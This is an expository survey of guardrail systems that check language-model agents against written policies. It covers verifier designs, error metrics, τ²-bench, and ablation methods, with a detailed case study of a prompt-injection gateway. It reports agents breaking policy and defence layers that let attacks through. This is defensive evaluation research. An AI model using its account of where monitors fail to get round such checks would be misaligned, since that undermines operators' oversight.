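# Ablation studies and cross-domain tests of guardrail systems built on language models

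## Guardrail systems, policies and the two tests

A guardrail system is software around a language model that checks what the model reads, writes or does against a policy, a written set of rules about what the model may do. The system can let an item through, block it, or send it back for another attempt. Guardrails are most clearly needed for agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like look up records, issue refunds and change bookings. A company can write its rules into the agent's instructions, but agents do not always follow them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents on customer-service tasks and found that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, which is still high for a business that cannot easily take back a refund.

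Research on these systems often uses two kinds of test. In an ablation study, researchers switch off one component, or replace its output with a fixed answer, to see what the component contributes. In a cross-domain test, they take a system that works under one policy, such as one for airline bookings, and run it under a policy from another domain, such as retail, privacy or finance. A domain here is a field with its own vocabulary, tools and typical violations.

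### A cancellation, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel an economy ticket she booked ten days ago without insurance, because her plans have changed. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes an airline policy written for testing agents, and one clause (a single rule within a policy) covers this case. The agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if she has insurance that covers her reason. None of these conditions holds, so the agent should refuse.

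An agent that overlooks the clause will call the cancellation tool with her reservation number, and the booking software will cancel the reservation. The policy text includes a warning to the agent that the software does not check the cancellation rules. Hong and colleagues observed that, for the same reason, an agent can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken.

A guardrail system uses a verifier to decide whether a single message or action complies with the policy. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests a verifier that sits between the agent and the booking system. Two unrelated systems share the name, so we call this one the PolicyGuard dialogue verifier. It examines only calls that would change something and lets look-ups through unchecked. It receives the proposed call, the policy and the conversation so far, marks each requirement as met or not met, and returns PASS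 or BLOCK.

A blocked call never reaches the booking system. The agent receives an error message of one to three sentences about what is missing or what to do next, and the conversation continues. In this case, the agent should tell the customer she can't cancel. If she had been entitled to cancel and the agent had only forgotten to ask for her reason, it could have asked and then retried the same call.

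### What can serve as a verifier

One common design is a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, describe the usual method, which is to draw up categories such as violence, profanity and criminal planning, collect examples of each, and fine-tune a model to recognise them. Such a classifier has no category for a cancellation on the tenth day. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two widely used guardrail models, do take the category definitions as part of their input, so an operator can swap in new ones. Only a test can show whether the model then applies the new definitions or falls back on the ones from its training.

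In a second design, used by the PolicyGuard dialogue verifier, a general-purpose language model receives the policy in its prompt and returns a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model. However, every check requires a model call, and the verdict comes with no guarantee. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the median passing check took 7.9 seconds, and the average time for an airline task rose from 32 to 45 seconds.

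Rules compiled into code or logic avoid the second problem, since the same input always yields the same verdict. ToolGuard, a 2025 system that Kang and colleagues use for comparison, turns a policy into Python functions that run before each tool call. Other systems translate clauses into formulas for a logic solver. Hong and colleagues call these symbolic guardrails, as opposed to neural ones, and argue that only symbolic guardrails can rule an action out. That is true of the compiled rule, but somebody, often another language model, has to translate the policy first, and if the translation is wrong, the guardrail enforces the wrong rule.

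Code can also judge a requirement only from the facts it receives, and two published counts seem to conflict on how many requirements it can check. Kang and colleagues reviewed the airline policy by hand and found that 29 of its 43 requirements, including all five on cancellation, cannot be checked from the call's arguments alone because they depend on the conversation or an earlier look-up. Hong and colleagues, working across three benchmarks, judged 74% of requirements symbolically enforceable, 95% of those by simple checks. Much of the difference probably comes from what information each group makes available to the code. A check inside the booking software can look up when the customer booked or whether the plane has left, and ToolGuard's functions do make such look-ups. It is harder to establish whether the customer agreed to the price after hearing it without reading what she wrote.

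Many systems combine these designs. In a layered pipeline, several checks run in order, and a later check may receive only what the earlier ones pass on.

### Counting a verifier's errors

The table gives invented counts for two verifiers that check the same 100 proposed actions, 20 of which break the policy. One verifier is reasonably selective, and the other blocks everything.

| | Selective verifier | Blocks everything |
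|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked (true positives) | 16 | 20 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 4 | 0 |
| Permitted actions blocked (false positives) | 8 | 80 |
| Permitted actions passed (true negatives) | 72 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of blocked actions that were violations, 16 out of 24 for the selective verifier. Recall is the share of violations that the verifier blocked, 16 out of 20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that the verifier blocked, 8 out of 80.

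A verifier that blocks every action has perfect recall, so recall alone doesn't show that a verifier can tell violations from permitted actions. F1 is a better guide, but it depends on the share of violations in the test set. If 80 of the 100 actions were violations, the block-everything verifier would have a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89 without distinguishing between actions. If all of the actions were violations, any verifier that blocked at least one would have a precision of 1.0.

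Liu and colleagues tested a small general model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on two sets of prompts built so that every item, or nearly every judgement that mattered, was "unsafe". Its recall was 0.99 on one set and 0.95 on the other. On a set of finance prompts that also contained harmless ones, its recall was 0.98 and its precision was 0.38. The model most likely labels almost everything unsafe.

Inside an agent, a false positive can make a whole task fail. Kang and colleagues describe a customer who confirmed a change and its payment in a full sentence. The verifier rejected the confirmation because it was not the literal word "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four trials with the verifier and in all four without it.

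### Tasks for agents: τ²-bench

To detect a guardrail that blocks too much, a researcher needs action tasks, where the agent must carry out a permitted request, as well as refusal tasks, where it must turn down a forbidden one. A verifier that blocks every change will score very well on refusal tasks but fail the action tasks.

Many studies take their tasks from τ²-bench, which includes the airline policy above. Part of its appeal is that it has a written policy, which many benchmarks lack. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent security and safety benchmarks and found that 61% gave the agent no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals with undefined key terms.

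In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer from a script, and the agent must handle the request with its tools while following the policy. Software then checks the result, mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the expected state. The airline domain has 50 tasks. Retail has 114 in the version that Kang and colleagues used (the original paper lists 115). Telecom also has 114, which Barres and colleagues sampled from 2,285 machine-generated combinations of phone faults. In telecom, the simulated customer has tools too, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card.

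Kang and colleagues divide the tasks very unevenly between refusal and action across the domains. Airline has 24 refusal and 26 action tasks, retail has 7 and 107, and telecom has 88 and 26. Because retail has only seven refusal tasks, each one moves its refusal score by 14 percentage points. The telecom refusal count is surprising for a domain built around repairing phones. Perhaps many of those 88 tasks just require no change to the company's own records, rather than involving a forbidden request.

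Simulated customers also make mistakes. Human annotators found an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. Some tasks were also faulty, and in March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the suite, released τ³-bench with corrections. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared the two versions and found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, while the airline and retail policy texts were byte-for-byte identical. *SEATauBench* (2026) reports that the telecom tasks did not change. Airline scores from before and after the corrections are therefore not comparable.

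### Success every time

A language-model agent may succeed at a task in one trial and fail at it in the next. PASS^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all k repeated trials, so PASS^1 is the ordinary average success rate.

Two agents can each succeed in 75% of trials and still have different PASS^4 scores. An agent that always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks and never the rest has a PASS^4 of 0.75. One that has an independent 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a PASS^4 of 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32. A business could build a service around the first agent because the business would know which requests to send elsewhere.

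Researchers often run more than k trials of a task. If an agent succeeded in c of n trials, the task contributes C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Three successes in four trials give 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and zero for k = 4.

The gap between average and consistent success is large. Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely average more than 80% success in the airline, retail and telecom domains. In Kang and colleagues' airline trials, GPT 5.4 without a verifier averaged 64% success but completed only 46% of the tasks in all four attempts. Mistakes by the simulated customer also affect PASS^4 more than average success, because one spoiled conversation is enough to fail the task.

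### How sure a score is

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured score, built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Few cases make a wide range. The PolicyGuard dialogue verifier blocked all 14 of the changes that GPT 5.4 attempted during airline refusal tasks, and the interval for its recall runs from 0.79 to 1.00; with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it blocked 3 out of 4, and the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.95. (Kang and colleagues count every attempted change in a refusal task as a violation, which is a convenient rule but not always a correct one.)

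McNemar's test compares two systems on the same tasks. It ignores the tasks on which both succeed or both fail, and computes how often coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. Across three airline agents, Kang and colleagues found 20 cases in which only the guarded agent passed all four trials and 5 in which only the unguarded one did. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a thousand. The true probability is likely somewhat higher, because the three agents faced the same 50 tasks and the 25 cases are therefore not fully independent.

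Both calculations, as used here, treat the policy as fixed. More airline tasks would narrow the interval for the airline policy but provide no information about a privacy policy. Most studies have only a few policies to compare.

### Two questions

Ablation is meant to identify which part of a guardrail system is responsible for its performance, and cross-domain testing is meant to determine whether the system still works under another policy. Answering one of these questions does not even partly answer the other.

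An ablation under the airline policy might show that the verifier needs the conversation, because nothing else records whether the customer agreed. Under a policy about which employees may open which files, the conversation may add nothing, or may only give a persuasive employee a way to influence the same verifier. The ablation would still be sound, but it measured what the component contributes under the clauses and violations of the airline policy, which differ from those of the file policy.

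Success in several domains also does not show which components caused it. A system with four components might do equally well in airline, retail and finance because one of them, a capable general model, makes every important decision while the other three add delay. The operator could find this out only by removing those three.

Running every ablation under every policy would address both questions at once, but the number of trials multiplies quickly. Kang and colleagues tested their full verifier in all three domains of τ²-bench, but they removed the conversation, and separately the policy text, only on the 50 airline tasks. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a telecom verifier needs the conversation as much as an airline verifier does.

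## What an ablation can show in theory

In an ablation, how much a component appears to contribute depends on which versions of the system the researcher compares. Kang and colleagues used the most familiar design, leave-one-out, when they removed only the policy text from their verifier. Under another design, the same component's contribution can look much larger or smaller, even if every measurement is correct.

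### Two filters

Suppose a company tests two filters on 100 forbidden actions. Filter A catches 80 and filter B catches 70. They have 60 catches in common, so together they catch 80 + 70 − 60 = 90. The table shows how much credit each filter gets under different designs.

| Design | Calculation for A | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 90 − 70 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
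| Each component alone | 80 − 0 | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Add one at a time, A first | 80 − 0 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Add one at a time, B first | 90 − 70 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Shapley value | (80 + 20) / 2 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Leave-one-out suits an operator who already runs both filters and wants to know what would happen if she switched one off. Without A, another 20 violations would get through, and without B, another 10. The 60 shared catches count for neither filter, because either one alone would still catch them, so the credits add up to only 30. Removing both filters would let 90 more violations through, so this total understates their combined effect.

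Testing each component alone is useful to someone who can use only one. It credits both components for each catch they share, so the credits add up to 150.

When components are added one at a time, their credits add up to the total effect, but the first filter gets credit for every attack that later filters would also have caught. Published figures that depend on this order are easy to misread. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, report that their last layer prevents about 60% of the attacks that get past the first two. If that layer came first, it would face a different and probably easier set of attacks, and its percentage could be quite different.

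The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a component's average gain over all possible orders. Filter A adds 80 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 50. For a system of n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of components that excludes i, and v(S) is the system's score with only the components in S active. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the value to divide credit among cooperating language models, lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares sum to the value that the full system creates, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes a result gets nothing, and the shares add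 up when two scoring games are combined.

These are sensible conditions for dividing credit, but they don't make the Shapley value a good guide to decisions. Neither installing A nor removing it would change the number of catches by 50. Calculating the value also requires a score for every subset of components, which means 8 runs for three components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. A researcher who tests all the subsets can calculate every figure in the table and see which components overlap.

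### Components that work only together

Suppose that one component looks up when a customer booked, and another compares the booking time with a 24-hour limit. Together they catch 90 violations, but neither catches any alone. Removing either one loses all 90, so leave-one-out scores each at 90, for a total of 180, while each has a Shapley value of 45. A developer who added one component at a time and kept only those that helped would discard both.

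Interactions in real systems are rarely this simple. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five parts of a question-answering agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With a small Llama model, tool use alone averaged an F1 of 0.233 over ten runs. Adding structured reasoning lowered this to 0.215 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.193, but adding both gave 0.220. Reflection therefore lowered the score when the agent had only tool use, but not when it also had structured reasoning. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, although the drop to 0.193 probably isn't.

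Liu warns developers against adding components one at a time and stopping when no addition helps. This is good advice, but one of the examples doesn't support it. According to Liu, the procedure stops at tool use alone on a mathematics benchmark, with 22% accuracy, while the best subset reaches 43%. But tool use plus reflection reaches 33% in Liu's results, so a developer who tried adding reflection next would have continued.

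### Three layers of a real guardrail

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests every subset of a three-layer guardrail. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in a user's message or a document the chatbot retrieves. Layer 1 screens the user's message, Layer 2 marks retrieved documents as less trusted than the operator's instructions, and Layer 3 checks the reply. Attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defence and 11.3% with all three layers, a reduction of 60.1 percentage points. The credits below, also in percentage points, are calculated from the published success rates.

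| | Alone | Left out of the full system | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, input | 27.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Layer 2, context | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Layer 3, output | 32.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 |
| Sum | 79.6 | 46.7 | 60.1 |

Layer 1 does better than Layer 2 when each works alone, but leaving out Layer 2 does more damage, probably because Layer 1 overlaps more with Layer 3. Layers 1 and 3 together achieve 15.3 points less than the sum of their separate reductions, while the shortfall for Layers 2 and 3 is only 3.4 points. An operator should therefore prefer Layer 1 to Layer 2 as a first layer, but keep Layer 2 if one of them has to be dropped from the full system.

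According to the abstract, the combined effect of the layers exceeds the sum of their individual contributions. This is false in percentage points, since the individual contributions add up to 79.6 and the combined effect is 60.1. Multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each layer is more favourable to the claim. If each layer independently stopped the same share of attacks that it stops alone, 17.3% of attacks would succeed against all three, and the measured figure of 11.3% is lower. Whether the layers reinforce each other therefore depends on the calculation, and a paper that makes the claim should state which one it uses.

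Testing all the subsets can also reveal results that need checking. Layers 2 and 3 together blocked 7.4% of harmless queries, but adding Layer 1 lowered this to 4.8%, although an extra screen would normally block more. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low figure to Layer 2 reducing the number of attacks that reach Layer 3. This does not account for the drop, because the false positive rate is calculated from harmless queries only and Layer 2 was already in place when the rate was 7.4%.

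Different measures can give the same component very different credit. *Spider-Sense* (2026) removed the quick first filter from its defence for agents and found that safety barely changed but efficiency fell sharply. An ablation that counted only successful attacks would have found the filter nearly useless. Such a count can also give a component too much credit if the component stops attacks by refusing to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three defensive layers on a system that answers questions about building rules. Every combination that included the layer for checking answers limited successful attacks by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions the attacker had targeted, and accuracy on clean data fell by as much as 74 points.

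### Four ways to intervene

All of these designs need a way to disable a component. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) distinguish four operations that researchers report as ablation. Their test case is BARBICAN, their research group's layered gateway for checking an agent's tool calls.

In a deletion, the researcher removes the component and anything that exists only because of it, such as the rule that selects its inputs. In a constant substitution, the component still receives its inputs, but the researcher replaces every answer with the same verdict, either "violation" or "no violation". The routing and default rules stay in place, so any change in the results must come from replacing the answers.

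A repair fixes a known fault in the component and changes nothing else, so it tests whether the system improves when the component does. A transplant replaces the component with one that has done well in independent tests, which shows whether a better component would help the system at all.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends a related test, replacing the component with a simpler standard alternative, and considers it the most rigorous design when such an alternative exists. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies this approach to an agent with four modules. Each module runs on either the model under test or a default model, which gives 16 combinations, and the agent has all four modules in every one.

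In Liu's experiment, for example, the instructions for tool use also told the agent how to submit an answer, so deleting tool use deleted those instructions too. Tool use has by far the highest Shapley value in the study, 0.177 on the question-answering benchmark, but Liu acknowledges that part of this value comes from being able to submit an answer at all. Replacing tool use with a version that kept the submission instructions but returned empty search results would have separated the two effects.

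### Where the unchecked inputs go

Deleting a verifier leaves its inputs without a verdict, so somebody has to decide what happens to them. The pipeline may let them through (fail open), block them (fail closed), or use any fallback the developers wrote for when the verifier is unavailable.

At a hypothetical company, early checks settle most refund requests and send 100 uncertain ones to a language-model verifier. Of these, 90 violate the policy and 10 are permitted. The pipeline pays those that the verifier labels "no violation" and that are under $50, and it blocks the rest. Twelve of the 100 requests are under $50, of which 4 are permitted and 8 are violations.

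Suppose the verifier is perfect. The company pays the 4 small permitted refunds and blocks everything else, so 94 of its 100 decisions are correct. In the other 6, it wrongly blocks permitted refunds that are over the limit. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes this verifier.

| What happens without a verdict | Correct decisions | Apparent contribution of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
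| Let everything through | 10 | 84 |
| Block everything | 90 | 4 |
| Fallback: pay refunds under $50 | 86 | 8 |

All three figures are accurate, but each measures a different change to the system. The figure of 84 comes mostly from paying out 90 refunds that the pipeline would have blocked under almost any verifier. In BARBICAN, the same choice raised the number of changed decisions from 12 to 674.

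Authors rarely seem to explain which reading they used. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions. None had been tested with a constant verdict. Only *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fully stated what happened to a component's inputs when the component was deleted. The sample is not a systematic review.

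### The most a routed verifier can contribute

In the refund example, even a perfect verifier improved only four decisions over blocking everything. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş prove a general limit of this kind, Observation 1. It applies to a pipeline that routes some inputs to a verifier, blocks those the verifier classifies as violations, and blocks by default anything that no rule releases. The admissible set contains the routed inputs that the pipeline would release if the verifier classified them as harmless. In the refund example, these are the 12 refunds under $50.

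The result needs three assumptions:

- The release rules depend on the verdict only through its class, "violation" or "no violation", and ignore how confident the verifier was.
- The verifier has no effect on inputs that the pipeline does not send to it.
- The pipeline has no memory, so a decision on one input cannot change how it handles a later one.

The first part of the observation is that changing the verdicts cannot alter a decision outside the admissible set. For example, if a $200 refund reaches the verifier, the pipeline blocks it whatever the verdict, because the amount is over the limit. The same holds for every routed input outside the admissible set. The second assumption rules out an effect on inputs that never reach the verifier, and the third rules out a delayed effect through later inputs. Any two verifiers can therefore produce different decisions only within the admissible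 set. The two constant verdicts do so for every input in the set, because "violation" blocks them all and "no violation" releases them all.

The second part limits how many correct decisions a verifier can add. Suppose the admissible set contains b permitted inputs and m violations, and the verifier releases b′ of the permitted inputs and m′ of the violations.

1. A constant verdict of "violation" releases nothing. Compared with this, the verifier gains b′ correct decisions and loses m′, so its net gain is b′ − m′, which cannot exceed b.
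2. A constant verdict of "no violation" releases the whole admissible set. Compared with this, the verifier correctly blocks m − m′ violations and wrongly blocks b − b′ permitted inputs. Its net gain is (m − m′) − (b − b′), which cannot exceed m.
3. The gain over the better constant is the smaller of these two gains, so it cannot exceed the smaller of b and m.

For the refunds, b is 4 and m is 8. A constant answer of "violation" gives 90 correct decisions and a constant answer of "no violation" gives 86. A verifier can beat the better constant answer by at most 4, which a perfect verifier does. A verifier that judges three-quarters of each kind correctly releases 3 permitted refunds and 2 violations, for 91 correct decisions, one more than the better constant answer. A coin toss would on average release 2 permitted refunds and 4 violations, for 88 correct decisions, which is worse than not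 asking a verifier.

Relaxing the release rule would give the company's verifier more influence, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the decisions. If a "no violation" verdict released a refund of any size, the admissible set would be all 100, and a perfect verifier would get every decision right. But a verifier that judged 80% of each kind correctly would release 8 permitted refunds and 18 violations. It would make 80 correct decisions, ten fewer than blocking everything. When nearly everything that reaches a verifier is a violation, the verifier has to be very accurate to do better than always blocking.

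If the pipeline releases nothing without a verdict, deleting the verifier has the same effect as having it always return "violation", which is why blocking everything in the earlier table also gave 90. If the pipeline instead lets everything through, different rules handle the inputs, and the result mostly measures those rules.

A researcher can find the admissible set by running the system twice, once with the normal verifier and once with every verdict fixed to "no violation". The admissible set is the routed inputs that the second run releases, and their labels give b and m. Both b and m count all errors equally, so a company that considers a wrongful payment much worse than a wrongful refusal would have to weight them.

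The assumptions fit a gateway that judges separate messages better than they fit a guardrail inside an agent. When the PolicyGuard dialogue verifier blocks a call, its error message affects what the agent tries next, which violates the third assumption. The admissible set also constrains little here, because a PASS releases any call the verifier checks, so the set contains all of them. The observation still describes a single verdict on a given call, but it doesn't limit how many tasks the verifier can cause to succeed or fail.

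### Removal inside neural networks

Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks ran into a similar problem earlier. To find out whether a component matters for a task, they commonly replaced its output with zero, its average output, or its output on some other input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that this removes the information the component supplied but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later parts of the network may then respond as if the input were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The resulting errors make the component look more important than it is.

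Their remedy is to replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because it amounts to picking a constant, possibly at random, and the average damage over several constants cannot be less than the damage from the best one. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as its average output, and 17.7% as much as an output borrowed from another input. Most of the apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from the replacement.

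Fail-open deletion of a verifier has much the same fault, since the measured loss includes the effects of a state that the rest of the pipeline was not built for. This is easier to fix, because such a verifier has only two constant verdicts and a researcher can try both. Researchers have not settled on a replacement value for components inside networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments but calls it arbitrary, and repeats those experiments with averages.

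Removal can also make a component look less important than it is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a network adjust when an earlier one is removed, so that the behaviour partly survives. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) adds that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. It proposes removing the main component first and then checking which other removals have become more damaging. The same procedure works on the two filters. Removing B loses 10 catches when A is running and 70 when A is already gone. The difference of 60 is the overlap, which leave-one-out did not credit to either filter.

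### Other data and other designs

An ablation result applies only to the cases tested. Krishnamachari therefore recommends separate tests on new data, and the same repeated runs and confidence intervals for the ablations as for the main result.

The ablation of *ADR*, a system that detects attacks on company agents, shows why policy checks in particular need to be tested on new data. When the developers removed the component that verifies actions against policies, recall rose from 0.667 to 0.675, a difference of less than one of the 42 attacks tested. They suggest that most attacks in their benchmark break obvious security rules, which the system can detect without consulting a policy. This is plausible, and if it is right, the result is very weak evidence about how much policy checks would matter on a benchmark of airline cancellations, where an action may be wrong only because a clause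 forbids it.

An ablation also cannot establish that a design is the best available. Liu's agent averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.220 with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection combined, a difference well within the noise. Yet removing any one part from the combination lowered the score, so a researcher who removed only one part at a time would have kept structured reasoning and reflection, which the agent could do without.

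## Experiments on layered pipelines

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried deletion, constant substitution, repair and transplant on the same stage of BARBICAN, their own group's gateway for tool calls. BARBICAN looks for prompt injection attacks in general, not breaches of one company's policy, so "violation" here means an attack. But it has the same layout as many policy guardrails, in which fast checks decide the clear cases and a slower model decides the doubtful ones.

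### The gateway and its control run

According to the design documents, BARBICAN has four tiers. The first matches each input against known attack patterns. The second, the semantic stage, scores how closely the input's meaning resembles known kinds of attack, and the third sets two thresholds on this score. Inputs that score between the thresholds go to the fourth tier, the arbitration stage, where a small neural classifier labels each one "violation" or "no violation". The gateway blocks these inputs unless a rule releases them.

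When the researchers logged what every stage did with every input, they found ten differences between the documents and the running system. The third tier was supposed to adapt its thresholds to recent traffic, but the thresholds never changed. The documents also leave out some steps that had a large effect. One re-examines requests that the tiers have allowed and can block them. Another applies five hand-written rules that send particular inputs to review. When the researchers deleted these rules, the system lost 937 correct decisions and gained 18, a larger loss than from deleting the arbitration stage. The developers had written the rules for patterns that their prompt generator produces, and that generator also supplied most of the test set.

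The test set has 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. With nothing switched off, the gateway made the same decision on every prompt as in its recorded evaluation, with an accuracy of 88.26%. It blocked 80.67% of the attacks and 4.16% of the harmless prompts. On a second machine, only two decisions differed, so a change of even a dozen decisions is more than run-to-run noise.

### Three ways to switch off one stage

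The arbitration stage received 7,453 of the prompts. The table shows how many of the gateway's decisions changed under each intervention on this stage.

| Intervention | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Delete the stage and treat its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Delete the stage and leave its inputs unresolved | 135 |
| Delete the stage and use the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Always answer "violation" | 12 |
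| Always answer "no violation" | 140 |

The gateway no longer blocked 673 attacks, so recall fell from 80.67% to 75.29%. Most of this loss occurs because the inputs now count as allowed and the rule that blocks unresolved inputs no longer applies to them, not because the classifier's answers are missing. The later check still blocks 6,767 of these inputs, and the other 686 get through, compared with 12 in the control run. A conventional ablation would probably report only the total of 674 changes, which would make the classifier seem to matter a good deal.

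Leaving the inputs unresolved changes fewer decisions because the blocking rule stays in force. It changes more decisions than the constant "violation" does, since one of BARBICAN's release rules can let an input through when there is no verdict. The gateway's fallback treats a missing verdict as a "violation", so its row matches the row for the constant "violation".

Replacing the classifier's answer with a constant "violation" changes 12 results, all for the better, so a fixed answer does better than the classifier. A constant "no violation" lets through another 140 attacks. The two constants produce different results on 152 inputs, which form the admissible set and are all attacks.

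Even a perfect classifier could only match one that always answers "violation", because the admissible set contains no harmless inputs. This is partly because 96.82% of the routed inputs are attacks, so a better classifier could have rescued at most the 237 harmless ones. The release rules also block all 237, whatever the classifier answers.

### A better classifier in the same place

The arbitration stage also had a fault. The software that splits text into units for the classifier used a setting meant for another family of models, so it inserted "unknown" markers between words. The researchers measured the effect using the classifier's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The faulty classifier's AUC on the test set was 0.392, worse than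 guessing. Correcting the setting raised it to 0.855.

The repair made the gateway slightly worse. Recall fell from 80.67% to 80.34%, and the false positive rate did not change. The repaired classifier returned "no violation" 2,747 times, about twice as often as before, and a larger share of those results were correct. But the gateway acts on that result only for inputs in the admissible set, all of which are attacks, so it released 53 attacks instead of 12.

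The researchers transplanted Prompt Guard 2, a public attack classifier, into the arbitration stage. The classifier had an AUC of 0.916 on the routed inputs and correctly classified 202 of them as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all 202. Only 16 decisions changed in the whole test set.

The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when the researchers put it in the semantic stage instead. Recall rose to 81.31% and the false positive rate fell to 3.69%, because semantic scores help determine which inputs the gateway blocks, allows or sends to arbitration. With Prompt Guard 2 in both stages, however, recall fell to 75.94%. The new semantic scores triggered a release rule that had never fired in the control run, which let through 735 inputs that the classifier had labelled harmless, most of them attacks. An admissible set is therefore specific to one configuration of the pipeline, and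 changing another stage can enlarge it.

The researchers also tested the gateway on 2,003 real prompts from outside the test set. BARBICAN caught only 31.2% of the attacks and blocked 18.0% of the harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% and blocked 16.9%. This poor result suggests that the 88.26% accuracy is a weak guide to how BARBICAN would perform in use. The prompts also provide a second test of the arbitration stage, since only 43.65% of the routed inputs in this set were attacks. The transplanted classifier recognised 114 harmless inputs there, but the release rules alone were enough to prevent it from changing any decision.

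### A cascade in which the stage earns its place

To test whether the result was specific to BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a two-stage cascade using stored scores from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 blocks inputs with high scores, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a small version of Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard returns "no violation", the cascade allows the input unless its Prompt Guard score was too high.

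| | BARBICAN | Public cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs routed to the second classifier | 7,453 | 3,541 |
| Share of these that are attacks | 96.82% | 47.75% |
| Admissible set | 152 | 2,009 |
| Harmless inputs in the admissible set | 0 | 1,231 |
| Decisions changed by deletion (inputs allowed) | 674 | 2,253 |
| Decisions changed by constant "violation" | 12 | 1,288 |
| Decisions changed by constant "no violation" | 140 | 721 |
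| Correct decisions gained over the better constant | −12 | 519 |

In the public cascade, deletion and substitution give similar figures, and both indicate that the stage matters. The admissible set contains 1,231 harmless inputs and 778 attacks. Labelling every input harmless would therefore give 778 wrong decisions, and no classifier could improve on that baseline by more than 778. Llama Guard achieved two-thirds of that maximum improvement.

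On the independent prompts, Llama Guard's AUC on the routed inputs fell from 0.913 to 0.560, which is close to guessing. Always answering "no violation" would have produced 11 more correct decisions than Llama Guard did, a difference well within chance. The stage is therefore useful on the researchers' own test set, but there is no good evidence that it would be useful elsewhere.

The researchers also varied which inputs reached the second classifier, taking sets of 3,000 from different parts of the first classifier's score range. When about half the inputs were attacks, Llama Guard achieved 70% of the possible gain in correct decisions, after the researchers retuned its threshold for those inputs. When at least 97% were attacks, no second classifier could have added more than 80 correct decisions. ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, ranked these inputs almost perfectly but added only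 31 to 52.

Without retuning, even a good classifier could do worse than the better constant baseline. Llama Guard did so once the share of attacks passed a point between 74% and 88%, depending on the release rule. A threshold that suits ordinary traffic produces too many "no violation" answers when nearly every input is an attack. An operator who adds a stricter first filter may therefore need to adjust the second classifier too.

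### When an ordinary ablation is trustworthy

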